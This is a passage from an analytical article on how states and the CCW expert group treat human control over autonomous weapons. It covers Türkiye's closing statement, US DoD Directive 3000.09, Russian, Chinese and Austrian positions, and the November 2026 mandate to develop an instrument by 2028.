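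Türkiye gave its own answer on the last day. It said that references to control and human judgement "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, and that a system may perform autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The first point is hardly controversial, since even someone who thinks a human must choose every target can accept a missile that flies the last kilometre by itself. The second point is broader, because those parameters could be the four kilometres, the forty minutes and the profile. Türkiye's examples were self-protection and navigation, not attacks on people, but it didn't limit the statement to those examples.

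The final report doesn't appear to go further than the December draft on this point. Neither the chair's nor Human Rights Watch's account of it mentions a duty to select each target, and Human Rights Watch would have had good reason to announce one.

### National policies

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Both versions require that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement over force need not mean manual control. It said that people can exercise this judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

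On that interpretation, the commander exercised human judgement when she chose the road, the hour and the profile. An American lawyer could still object that she judged badly, but he could not object under the directive merely because no operator selected the man.

The 2023 version does treat people differently from objects in deciding which weapons need review. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt if an operator supervises them and they engage only materiel, such as incoming missiles. A weapon that selects people doesn't qualify for that exemption, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The revision also applies the department's AI principles, which include making systems "traceable". The Pentagon had therefore accepted that word for its own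 weapons three years before it disappeared from the Geneva text. But the directive is internal policy, and the department can rewrite it without the consent of Congress or other countries.

Russia told the September meeting that human control over these weapons is important for complying with IHL, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. If every state may choose its own form of control, the commander's army can decide that forty minutes and a profile are enough, and outsiders cannot point to an agreed standard that it failed to meet. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the application of international law.

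In its statement there, China welcomed the report and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate, but did not describe what human control should involve. It had been more specific in a 2022 working paper, which separated acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons. Among other features, unacceptable weapons cannot be stopped by anyone once they have started, and they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. The munition over the road has a fixed network, so it lacks at least the second feature, and an army could remove the first by adding a recall function. China's unacceptable category is so narrow that it might not include any weapon an army would want to use.

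None of these three powers has accepted that a human must select each target. Austria takes a stricter tone, saying that humans must always remain in control, but it also does not specify whether that control must extend to each individual target.

### The mandate of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to limit or prevent killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference's Swiss president explained in The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’* that some countries had objected to the word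 "negotiate".

The parties left the instrument's legal nature undecided, which matters more than the choice of verb. Anews reports that the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, with a binding protocol among the options. By 2028, states might have a treaty, a political declaration or nothing. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed the mandate as a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

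Both descriptions are accurate. The expert group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and it is now to develop the instrument itself. But the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028, and the consensus rule gives each of them a veto. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations before the conference, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, but a majority isn't enough to adopt any text under the consensus rule.

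Support is wider outside the convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. States that want a stricter rule could write a treaty among themselves, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could require a human to select every person targeted and restore the duty to make each strike traceable. It would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined the mine ban.
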